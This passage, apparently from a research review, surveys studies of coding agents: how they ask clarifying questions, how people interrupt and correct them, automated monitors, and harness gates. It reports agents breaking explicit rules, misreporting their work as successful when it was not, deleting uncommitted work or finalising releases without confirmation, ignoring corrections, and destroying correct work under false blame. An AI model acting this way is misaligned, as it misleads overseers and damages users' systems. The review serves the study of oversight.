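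The results depended heavily on what the instruction left out. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and followed its rules, including any missing from the instruction.

| Missing from the instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
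| The rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent usually fails to finish if its instructions leave out the goal, so the person can see that something went wrong. Missing rules are harder to notice, because the agent finishes as often as it does with complete instructions but breaks the rules. For example, if the sales manager forgets to mention that customers' names must not leave the database, the agent might list the ten largest customers by name in an appendix, and the report would still look finished.

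The zero in the last row is partly a product of the design. Huang and colleagues gave agents tools whose use broke the rules, then removed the rules from the instruction. A new employee who hadn't been told the rules would break them too. The more useful result is that agents rarely asked what they were allowed to do.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete instruction. When the goal was missing from the instruction, success rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When rules were missing, it rose only from zero to 3.2%, because few agents had asked. Having a well-informed person available to answer questions would therefore do little to prevent most broken rules. Someone would have to watch the work and step in, or the harness would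 have to enforce the rules.

### When the answer arrives

An agent can ask a good question too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the sales report, in which an agent takes 30 actions to build the wrong table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. To measure the effect of delay, the researchers took 84 tasks from LHAW, a benchmark of 285 task variants with information about the goal, inputs, constraints or context deliberately removed. The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, the researchers supplied the missing information in a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent needed when its instructions were complete.

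They propose an upper limit on what a late answer can be worth:

value of a late answer ≤ value of the same answer at the start × (1 − *C*).

Here *C* is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing fact. Suppose an answer about the quarters would have saved 20 minutes at the start. If 60% of the actions so far depended on the choice of quarters, the answer can now save at most 8 minutes.

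The limit holds only if the agent can't undo those actions. It can't unsend an email to the board, but it can rebuild a table in a draft. The formula also gives odd results at the start of a job. If the first action depends on the missing fact, *C* is 100% and the answer is worth nothing at that point. If the second action doesn't depend on it, *C* falls to 50%, and the answer can regain half its original value. The formula works better as a rough picture of why delay does more harm in some jobs than in others.

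The next table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use connected tools and take 6 to 20 actions, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of software repairs.

| Missing fact | Complete instruction | Answer at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
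| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal did lose three-quarters of its benefit between the start and the 30% mark. But on SWE-Bench Pro, an answer about the goal still raised success from 46% to 71% when it came at the 90% mark. Information about inputs had already lost most of its value by the 30% mark on MCP-Atlas, where agents that got an answer at 30% or 50% did only three points better than agents that got none.

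They also state that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer, but their figures contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned of a missing constraint 90% of the way through the task succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned it. Late answers about goals and inputs helped too. Only late answers about inputs on MCP-Atlas clearly lowered success below the level with no answer.

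The difference between the benchmarks may come from how easily an agent can revise its work, since code stays editable to the end. But part of the difference is an artefact, because some of the software repairs took a single action, so the "late" answer arrived at the start. The samples are also small, with 18 to 31 model-task pairs in each row. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents did better with an early answer about inputs than with a complete instruction, which is probably noise.

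The safest reading is that early answers are better, but late ones are usually still worth giving if the work can be changed. If the manager remembers on Saturday that the quarters are fiscal, they should tell the agent, even if the report is nearly done.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first questions came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work. The researchers classify GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but it may have asked too little, since every task lacked some information and it asked nothing in 48% of its sessions. The tasks were so hard that GPT-5.2 completed only 3% of them and Claude 11%, too few to show whether the questions helped.

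### Which facts to ask for

An agent with only a few minutes of someone's time should ask for the facts that matter most. *Asking What Matters*, by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), examines which facts those are in software repair. The researchers removed different combinations of information from fault reports and gave 700 of the shortened reports to one agent, which couldn't ask questions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7% with the shortened ones.

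They then used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among several factors by averaging the effect of each one over many combinations of the others. Information about the error itself, such as the message the program printed when it failed, scored highest, at 0.18. Guidance on how to make the repair scored 0.10, and a description of what the program should have done scored 0.06. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is tentative. It is plausible, though, because an error message often points to the code that needs repair, while a description of correct behaviour leaves the agent to find it.

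A question about an important fact is still useless if the person doesn't know the answer. By the researchers' measure, only 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable, in that they asked about something missing from the short report but present in the full one. Users can typically answer questions about things they can see or do, such as "Which Python version?", but they usually can't say in what order the program's internal components run. As the agents asked more questions, the share of answerable ones fell and success stopped rising.

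The full reports only approximate what users know. A real user might know more than they wrote down, or could run a command to find out. But the result fits the previous section's condition that a question is worth asking only if the person's answer is likely to be better than the agent's guess. The sales manager knows which quarters the report should cover, but probably not which of two database fields records the date of a return.

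### Training agents to ask

The same researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model whose only task is to write questions before another agent starts work. They rewarded it for questions that the report didn't already answer, that were specific to the fault, that the user could answer, and that asked for the more valuable kinds of information.

| Questions written by | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Share of loss recovered |
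|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 69% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 75% |
| Not needed (full report) | 41.6% | 0 | 100% |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by only three repairs across 250 faults, which could easily be chance. The difference in questions is clearer, as CLARITI asked 41% fewer. When trained without the reward for answerable questions, the agent solved 24.4% of the tasks, hardly more than when it asked no questions at all. CLARITI sometimes asked nothing, although the researchers didn't directly train it to do so. In one such case, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer.

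Trinh and colleagues trained an agent to ask questions while it worked. They gave Qwen3 32B a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward equal to the share of blockers it found. Precision, recall and task success all rose on 30 new tasks of each type. A model trained only on database queries also asked better questions in software repair, and vice versa. This suggests the model learned something general about noticing gaps, although 30 tasks is a small test.

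These rewards strongly encourage the model to ask questions. In a task with four blockers, finding one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55. A question is therefore worth asking whenever it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker. Every task in the benchmark also contains at least three blockers, so the model never trains on instructions that are already complete, for which it should ask no questions.

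Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model on a mixture of clear and ambiguous queries. Most of their work concerns questions about financial tables, such as a query about a company's losses that doesn't say which year. Their method, CIGAsk, gives separate rewards for deciding when to ask and for asking well. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous query, loses 0.3 if it fails to, loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear one, and gets nothing for answering a clear one directly. The reward for the question itself is

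0.3 × [log P(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)].

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, its logarithm rises by about 1.1 and the reward is 0.33. Vague questions such as "Could you provide more context?" tend to get no reward because the replies leave the probability unchanged. A fixed copy of the model calculates these probabilities. When the model in training scored its own questions instead, it asked about only 23% of the ambiguous queries.

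Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B never asked for clarification. Afterwards it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous queries and 26% of the clear ones. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a similar rate for another trained model, which asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of all cases. Neither test involved long agent tasks, but they show that training can get a model to ask when it otherwise would not.

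It is harder to keep the model from asking questions when nothing is missing. Only about 16% of the queries in the financial dataset are ambiguous. Out of 100 queries from this dataset, the CIGAsk model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so roughly three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. A person who gets that many unnecessary questions may start answering without thinking or turn the questions off.

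The rewards also fix the penalty for a needless question during training, regardless of what tasks the agent later does. The CIGAsk model loses 0.3 for either a needless question or a missed one. An agent trained this way might ask too often about an internal sales report and too rarely about one that goes to investors.

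## How people interrupt and correct agents in real use

Agents ask few questions, so people often have to steer them without being asked. They can interrupt an agent while it works, or wait until it stops and then say what is wrong. Usage records show how often people do each and what prompts them.

### From approving to watching

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy compared how Claude Code users with different levels of experience supervise the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, which increased to more than 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

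Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. Newcomers who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Users on auto-approve have to watch the work and interrupt when something goes wrong. If interruptions are independent, a rate of 5% per turn means that about 19% of four-turn sessions contain at least one, and a rate of 9% means about 31%.

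Experience may not be the whole cause. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that often may have preferred auto-approve from the start. Anthropic adds that they may take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions, and that the default settings make newcomers more likely to approve each action.

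The study also covers agents that other companies build on Claude. People were involved in some way in 87% of those agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people are less involved in tasks that require many decisions from the agent.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models probably needed less help, so the drop doesn't show that the earlier interventions were useless.

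Anthropic's follow-up in June suggests that subject knowledge also matters. Experts let the agent do more on its own, with each message setting off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. They were also more likely than novices to rescue a session that ran into trouble. Novices gave up on such sessions without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

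### Why agents stop and why people stop them

For the February study, Claude read samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and grouped the reasons behind them. The table lists the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details it lacked | 32% |
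| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About one interruption in seven came from someone who had what they needed or wanted to do the next step by hand, so the interruption rate is not an error rate. None of the listed reasons is social pressure, although a user who "corrects" something that was already right would probably be counted under the first reason.

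On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can partly tell when it is uncertain, but cautions that Claude may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments. Features such as plan mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may also affect the count, according to Anthropic.

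All of this data comes from one provider. Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking them against the underlying conversations, but they tested some against internal data.

In an independent dataset, by contrast, users interrupted the agent more often than it stopped to ask for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the September 2026 version, users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns, and it asked for clarification in about 3%.

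The two studies may be counting different things. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only questions that agents ask through a dedicated tool, which agents in the dataset used 8,601 times in total across 229,000 prompts. That count would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic's classifier may catch such questions, because Claude reads the text. The studies also cover different users. Those in SWE-chat are early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. It is unsafe to say whether users or agents stop the work more often until someone applies one definition to both sets of logs.

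### Corrections after the agent has stopped

Users mostly correct agents between turns. In SWE-chat, after about 46% of Claude Code's turns, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Including interruptions raises the figure to 50%.

Agents can still get the job done despite such friction. A model rated each session from 0 to 100 and gave 87.5% of them at least 50. These ratings probably overstate how well sessions usually go, because a developer who throws away everything the agent did may never publish the log.

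People pushed back about equally often whether the agent wrote almost all of the code or only some of it. But when the agent wrote almost all of it, each 1,000 lines of new code introduced 0.47 security flaws that an automatic scanner could detect, compared with 0.15 when the person and agent shared the writing and 0.12 when the person wrote it all. The projects may have differed in other ways, but it is also likely that people object to problems they can see, such as a button that doesn't work, and don't notice security flaws.

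Interruptions are especially common when an agent leaves plan mode to start work. This was the agent's last step in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it makes up only 0.1% of all the steps agents take. Some of these cases may be users turning down a plan. Either way, users who object at this point have nothing to undo, since the agent hasn't changed anything yet.

### Seven ways agents go wrong

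In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what people were objecting to. They combined an early release of SWE-chat with logs from a second tool, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. They define "misalignment" as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back.

To find these episodes, GPT-5.4 read each whole session and quoted the log as evidence for each episode. The same model then checked the episodes and discarded 46% because the quotations did not support them. Some, for example, reflected the model's own criticism of the agent when the developer had not complained. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% genuine.

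| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had set | 38.33% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Announced that an upload or a test had succeeded when it had not |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Broke a feature that used to work |
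| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Blamed the cache for a fault in one file |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changed code in response to a question |
| Gave malformed commands | 2.87% | Used the wrong path |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can take several forms.

Misreporting matters most when nobody is watching the agent work. A developer who sees "the upload succeeded" can look for the file and complain a minute later if it is missing. A sales manager who comes back on Monday may have little besides the agent's own account of what it did over the weekend. If the agent says the totals match the database but never compared them, the manager has no particular reason to check.

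Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. The share involving faulty code and misdiagnosis shrank, while the share involving broken rules and misreporting grew. But the trend in misreporting is weak. Tang, Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in either group when they looked separately at agents inside code editors and agents in the terminal, where developers type commands. Misreporting is more common in the terminal, and terminal sessions came to make up more of the data, which could account for much of the overall rise.

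### Failures that nobody complains about

The study's logs contain a visible resolution for only 1,504 of the 16,118 episodes (9.33%). In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. In 5.52% the developer took over, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself. The 91.49% figure therefore describes about 8.5% of all episodes, and it doesn't measure the share of an agent's mistakes that people catch. How most episodes ended is unknown, partly because developers are more likely to report a failure than to write back when something works.

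The design also makes a high figure almost inevitable, because an episode enters the data only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. If an agent notices and fixes its own mistake before anyone complains, the mistake isn't counted. The 2.99% is therefore a poor measure of how often agents correct themselves.

For the same reason, the method can't find failures in a session without a person. If the sales agent reported on the wrong months over the weekend, the log would contain one instruction and no complaint, so the method would count the session as free of misalignment. Something similar may already affect the data, because in at least half of the 517 Codex sessions the developer sent no more than one message, so there was no later message that could contain an objection.

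Terminal sessions had 0.051 episodes per user message, compared with 0.132 in code editors. Developers tend to delegate broader tasks in the terminal and work more closely with the agent in an editor. The lower rate could mean that terminal agents made fewer mistakes, or that their users noticed fewer. Damage from terminal agents spread further. It affected the state of the project, for instance through a commit to the wrong branch, in 31% of damaging episodes and reached external systems in 8%, compared with 13% and 2% in editors.

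Finding failures in unattended work requires examining the work itself. At Meta, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (*Wink*, 2026) identified common faults in sessions that developers had marked with a "dislike", then had models search for the same faults in about 43,000 sessions from five weeks of ordinary use. The models found at least one fault in 29% of these sessions. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16% of sessions, repeatedly failed to use a tool properly in 14%, made changes nobody had requested in 7% and got stuck in a loop in 5%.

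This method doesn't need anyone to complain during the session, so it could also work on agents that run alone. But it looks only for the kinds of fault that developers had complained about before, so it can miss others. A loop is visible in the record of the agent's steps, while a report on the wrong quarter looks like correct work. The researchers also accepted a classifier if at least 80% of its alarms were correct, so the true share of sessions with these faults may be lower than 29%.

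### Damage that a later correction can't undo

In 90.5% of the episodes that Tang, Chen and colleagues found, late correction meant that the developer lost effort or trust, but the system was not damaged. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. That count is rough, since the model's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time. It also comes from sessions in which a developer was there to object.

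In these 11 episodes, agents typically crossed a limit that the developer had explicitly set. One finalised a software release without confirmation. Another rewrote a project's version history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work. A third downgraded core packages in a model training environment.

A clarifying question at the start would have changed little in such cases, because the developer had already stated the rule. A request for confirmation just before the release would have returned the decision to the developer, if they read it. The programmer Simon Willison argues that people who have to click "OK" every few steps no longer provide any protection. Stopping the agent could have saved the uncommitted work only if the developer had seen the command coming, because a deletion can take less than a second.

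In a SWE-chat example that went better, a developer asked an agent to update a project's README, the file that explains what the project is and how to use it. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the developer interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The interruption worked because someone was watching and the agent's first wrong step did no lasting harm. In an unattended overnight run, the agent would have carried on installing. If its first wrong step had been a deletion, even an attentive developer would have been too late.

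Anthropic judged that 0.8% of actions by agents that other companies build on Claude were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If these actions were spread evenly, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, so most long jobs may contain none and some may contain dozens. Most irreversible actions are harmless, since an agent that answers customers is supposed to send emails. Anthropic also could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, so the 0.8% is only a rough guide to how often a person would need to step in beforehand.

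### One person and many agents

People can interrupt only the agents they are watching, and most people outside the AI companies still run few at once. Johnston and colleagues found that about two-thirds of outside Codex users never had two agents running at the same time during a week of June 2026. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* reports that 84% of Claude Code users ran at most two at once.

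By contrast, only 11% of OpenAI's own staff kept to a single agent that week, and 29% had five or more running at some point. An employee at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in a day. If that person spent eight hours only supervising, each hour of agent work would get less than seven minutes of attention on average.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, the company's agents spent six hours in interactive sessions for every hour employees worked. Employees could therefore give at most ten minutes of attention to each agent hour, even if they had no meetings or other work. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce.

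Staff have responded by supervising indirectly, using agents that manage other agents and tools that show what the agents are doing. Neely (2026) notes in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* that this "meta work" grew from 10% to 22% of agent sessions in six months.

In an extreme case, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, says he manages tens of thousands of agents at once on some days (Fortune, 2026). With 10,000 agents and an eight-hour day, he would have less than three seconds for each. At that scale, a person can set goals and look at summaries but can't follow what any particular agent is doing.

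The agents also spend much of their time waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, attributes 80% of the delays in Anthropic's sessions to agents waiting for human input. Such figures overstate the burden of oversight. Neely points out that an agent counts as idle when its user has gone home for the night. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the company's study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Idle time matters little unless somebody needs the agent's result. Still, a company that regards waiting as waste has a reason to let its agents ask for input less often and run alone for longer.

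More attention wouldn't guarantee independent judgment either. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. 86% of the time, the analysts chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

### How agents respond to a correction

An interruption helps only if the agent then does something different. The most detailed figures on this come from Meta, where Nanda and colleagues built a system that corrects agents automatically. A second model reads the record of the agent's steps at regular intervals while the agent works. If it detects a fault, it inserts an instruction that the developer doesn't see into the agent's context. In one case, a developer had asked for a review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code itself. After the second model inserted an instruction to use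 the tool, the agent used it.

In sessions with a single correction, 91% of the agents recovered, meaning they made progress and did not repeat the fault in the next 15 steps. In sessions with several corrections, 79% recovered. Agents caught in loops recovered least often in that second group, at 74%.

These rates overstate what the corrections achieved, because some agents would have recovered without them. Nanda and colleagues saw agents get back on track before a late correction arrived. In a separate comparison, their detector found a fault in 18.6% of its checks when agents received no corrections and in 15.1% when they did, a reduction of about a fifth. In a 15-day trial on live traffic, the system reduced engineers' interventions by 4.2%. Mid-task corrections evidently help, but much less than one would infer from the 91% figure.

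In a sample of sessions where the agent did not recover, the researchers found that the agent had ignored the correction in 37%. Other agents gave up too early or ran into broken tools. About 15% of corrected sessions ended without recovery, so agents ignored the correction in roughly one corrected session in 18.

Agents sometimes disregard people too. In one SWE-chat session, an agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's repeated corrections, and never checked its assumption about which setting was responsible. Tang, Chen and colleagues also describe agents that kept breaking a rule after several reminders. They attribute 36% of all episodes to a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received, and only 4% to losing track of something from earlier in the session. They could not determine the cause of another 27%. These findings suggest that repeating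 an instruction may not be enough to make an agent follow it.

Corrections in one session also don't reliably prevent trouble in the next. After a session with an episode, the next session on the same project had a 52% chance of containing one, compared with 34% otherwise. Part of this difference must come from some projects being harder than others. But an agent that starts a session without notes from the last one can't know what the developer corrected, so the developer has to notice the same mistake again.

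None of these studies measures how often the corrections were right. Meta's detector raises some false alarms, so an agent that ignored its message may occasionally have been right to do so. The logs of human pushback record that a developer objected, but usually not whether the objection was justified.

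## When human correction improves the work and when it damages it

Corrections and social pressure arrive in the same messages, so an agent working without a manager in the conversation receives neither. Whether this improves the work depends on how often the manager would object to wrong work and to right work, and on how readily the agent would yield to each kind of objection.

### Adding up repairs and damage

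The following model is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any study. An agent's work is right with probability *a*. A person objects to wrong work with probability *d* and to right work with probability *f*. The agent yields to valid objections with probability *y* and to invalid ones with probability *z*. (These two were called *a* and *s* in the inequality in the first section.) If yielding always repairs wrong work and always spoils right work, the person changes the share of right results by

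net change = (1 − *a*) × *d* × *y* − *a* × *f* × *z*.

Suppose the manager objects to 60% of wrong reports and 10% of right ones, and the agent yields to 90% of valid objections and 50% of invalid ones.

| Agent is right | Wrong reports repaired | Right reports spoiled | Net change | Share of objections that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.8 points | 4.0 points | +6.8 points | 60% |
| 90% | 5.4 points | 4.5 points | +0.9 points | 40% |
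| 95% | 2.7 points | 4.8 points | −2.1 points | 24% |

The manager is equally perceptive in all three rows, but a better agent leaves fewer mistakes to catch and more correct work to object to. The sum turns negative once the agent is right more than 91.5% of the time. To help the agent that is right 95% of the time, the manager would have to object to fewer than 5.7% of its correct reports.

This count treats all errors as equally harmful. Out of 1,000 reports from the 95% agent, 50 are wrong, and the manager's objections repair 27 of them but spoil about 47 correct ones. Suppose one of the 50 errors would send customers' records to the whole board, which does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors. The manager has a 54% chance of preventing it, which is equivalent to repairing 54 ordinary errors. Adding the repairs to the other 49 brings the benefit to about 80, well above the harm from the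 47 spoiled reports. The objections do more good than harm if the severe error is more than about 39 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

Yielding to a mistaken objection can also cause severe harm. If one in 50 of the spoiled reports did as much damage as the leaked records, the manager's objections would do as much harm as about 142 ordinary errors, and the sum would be negative again. So it matters whether a mistaken objection can cause a disastrous error, as well as whether the agent can make one.

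The model can overstate how much the manager's corrections help, because an agent might have fixed some of its mistakes on its own. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted errors in answers and had Gemini 3 Flash revise them. It dealt with the error in 90.9% of cases with a user's comment and 81.7% without one, so most of the repairs would have happened anyway.

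### Which work people object to

The best evidence on *d* and *f* comes from ordinary chat. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares how often people push back when the assistant's position is correct and when it is incorrect, as rated by a judge model. Whether the assistant had agreed with the users made more difference than whether it was right. When it had disagreed with them, they pushed back in 23.8% of cases if its position was incorrect and 19.3% if it was correct. When it had agreed, the rates were 12.2% and 7.2%.

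If a manager objected to work at the first pair of rates and the agent yielded as before, objections would help only if the agent was right less than 69% of the time. This estimate is shaky because the comparison was exploratory, and when Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled a sample of 150 disagreements, the rates were 27% and 14%, which raises the limit to 78%. People can probably judge an agent's work better than a debatable position in chat, since a program crash is clear evidence of a fault. But a sales report gives few such signs, and the manager who believes there is a currency error will object specifically to the correct explanation.

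A model playing the user distinguished incorrect positions from correct ones much better than the real users did. In the disagreements, it pushed back on 48.8% of incorrect positions and 21.1% of correct ones. Experiments that use simulated users to correct an agent may therefore overstate the value of human correction.

### Yielding to the right objections

An agent can avoid ever spoiling correct work by ignoring all feedback, so a test has to score its responses to valid objections too. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) does this by checking each requirement of a task before and after feedback. If the agent breaks a requirement it had met, that is a false reversal. If it fixes one it had not met, that is a successful correction. The two rates combine into

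balanced accuracy = [(1 − false reversal rate) + successful correction rate] ÷ 2.

An agent that always yields scores 50%, and so does one that never yields. The compliant agent in the illustration scores 70%, because it accepts 90% of valid corrections and half of invalid ones. A stubborn agent that accepted 50% of valid corrections and 10% of invalid ones would also score 70%, but which agent is more useful to the manager depends on how accurate they are before any objection. If both were right 80% of the time, objections would raise the stubborn agent's accuracy by 5.2 points and the compliant agent's by 6.8. If both were right 95% of the time, the stubborn agent would gain 0.6 points and the compliant agent would lose 2.1. So developers have reason to make agents harder to persuade as the agents become more accurate, even if they get no better at telling good objections from bad.

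In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Kaafar and colleagues (2026) measure how much more readily a model yields to correction than to manipulation, apart from how readily it yields overall. A plain capitulation rate mixes the two. They apply signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well someone distinguishes a signal from noise separately from how readily they report one. They tested seven models on factual answers and on customer-support work, where the agent may change an account only for a verified user.

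The apparent source of an objection can matter as much as its content. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, gave agents a false finding about an image they had already read correctly. The agents gave up the correct answer far more often when the finding came as a quotation from a radiologist than when it came from a tool they had called. The wording also differed, so the source may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that an agent might abandon a correct explanation for a drop in sales because a senior manager disagrees, even if the manager doesn't know the cause.

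### Correct work, false accusations

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage an agent does when a person wrongly blames its work. Its benchmark, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks in coding, web services, social media, file management, system operations and financial transactions. In about half, the agent inherits correct work and records that explain it. In the rest, it first does the work itself. The agent then receives a suggestion, from a person or from something in the workspace, that this work has caused a problem.

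The suggestion is always false, but the agent can't prove it. The fact that would settle the matter is somewhere the agent can't access, such as a supplier's dashboard, and the workspace contains only the reasons for the existing work. The accuser also doesn't say what to change. Under the benchmark, the correct response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

In one task, a senior engineer blames a website's approved security certificate for a certificate mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol found that there was no replacement and recognised that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. The researchers measure harm by replaying a fixed set of later events on whatever the agent leaves behind. In this task, the events are 60 attempts to connect securely, which all succeed with the certificate in place and fail without it.

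The table shows eight of the 14 models tested in Claude Code. The last column counts runs in which the agent correctly used the evidence for its work in its stated decision, but then damaged the work anyway.

| Model | Accepted blame | Damaged the work | Damaged it despite using the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% | 7.0% |
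| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% | 3.3% |
| Hy3 | 17.0% | 30.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% | 1.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% | 6.8% |

The weakest models mostly accept the blame and then act on it. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely does either, but in 59% of the runs where it did cause damage, it had first used the evidence properly. This resembles the chat experiments in which models kept the correct fact in their reasoning but gave it up in their replies. A person who reads only the agent's analysis could be reassured just before the agent causes damage.

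Persistence can lead an agent to abandon a sound decision. A teammate told Claude Opus 5 that a policy it could not access capped a checkout service at eight connections. The agent found that the service needed about 60 and refused to change the limit without seeing the policy. When the teammate repeated the claim and named the policy document, the agent treated this as the proof it had asked for, cut the limit from 64 to eight, and rewrote the project's records to match. Claude Sonnet 5 continued to insist on seeing the document.

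A direct accusation led to damage in 46% of runs, compared with 12% when nobody made an accusation and the only source of doubt was the agent's own muddled notes. That is a point in favour of working alone. But the highest rate, 54%, came from tasks in which the project's files already contained misleading instructions, often followed by a complaint from a person, and an agent running overnight would still read those files. These rates come from different tasks, so the type of accusation may not explain all of the difference.

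Mao, Qian and colleagues also conclude that agents protect work they have just finished less well than work they inherit, but their evidence is weak. Agents damaged their own new work in 38.5% of runs and inherited work in 34.6%, but the average harm was slightly lower for the new work.

### What the gate blocks

The same researchers tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, running each model in four harnesses. The first is a written rule that the agent must find new, checkable evidence in the workspace before it reverses verified work. The second is a gate in the harness that blocks irreversible actions until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms a second time. The third is the same gate, turned on only when the recent transcript shows signs that the agent is accepting false blame or overlooking evidence.

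| Safeguard | Runs with damage | Average harm (0–100) | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 34.4 | – |
| Written rule | 13.2% | 11.4 | 67% |
| Gate on all irreversible actions | 11.9% | 9.6 | 72% |
| Gate triggered by warning signs | 10.8% | 8.9 | 74% |

The triggered gate did best, but the written rule achieved most of the same reduction and needs no changes to the harness.

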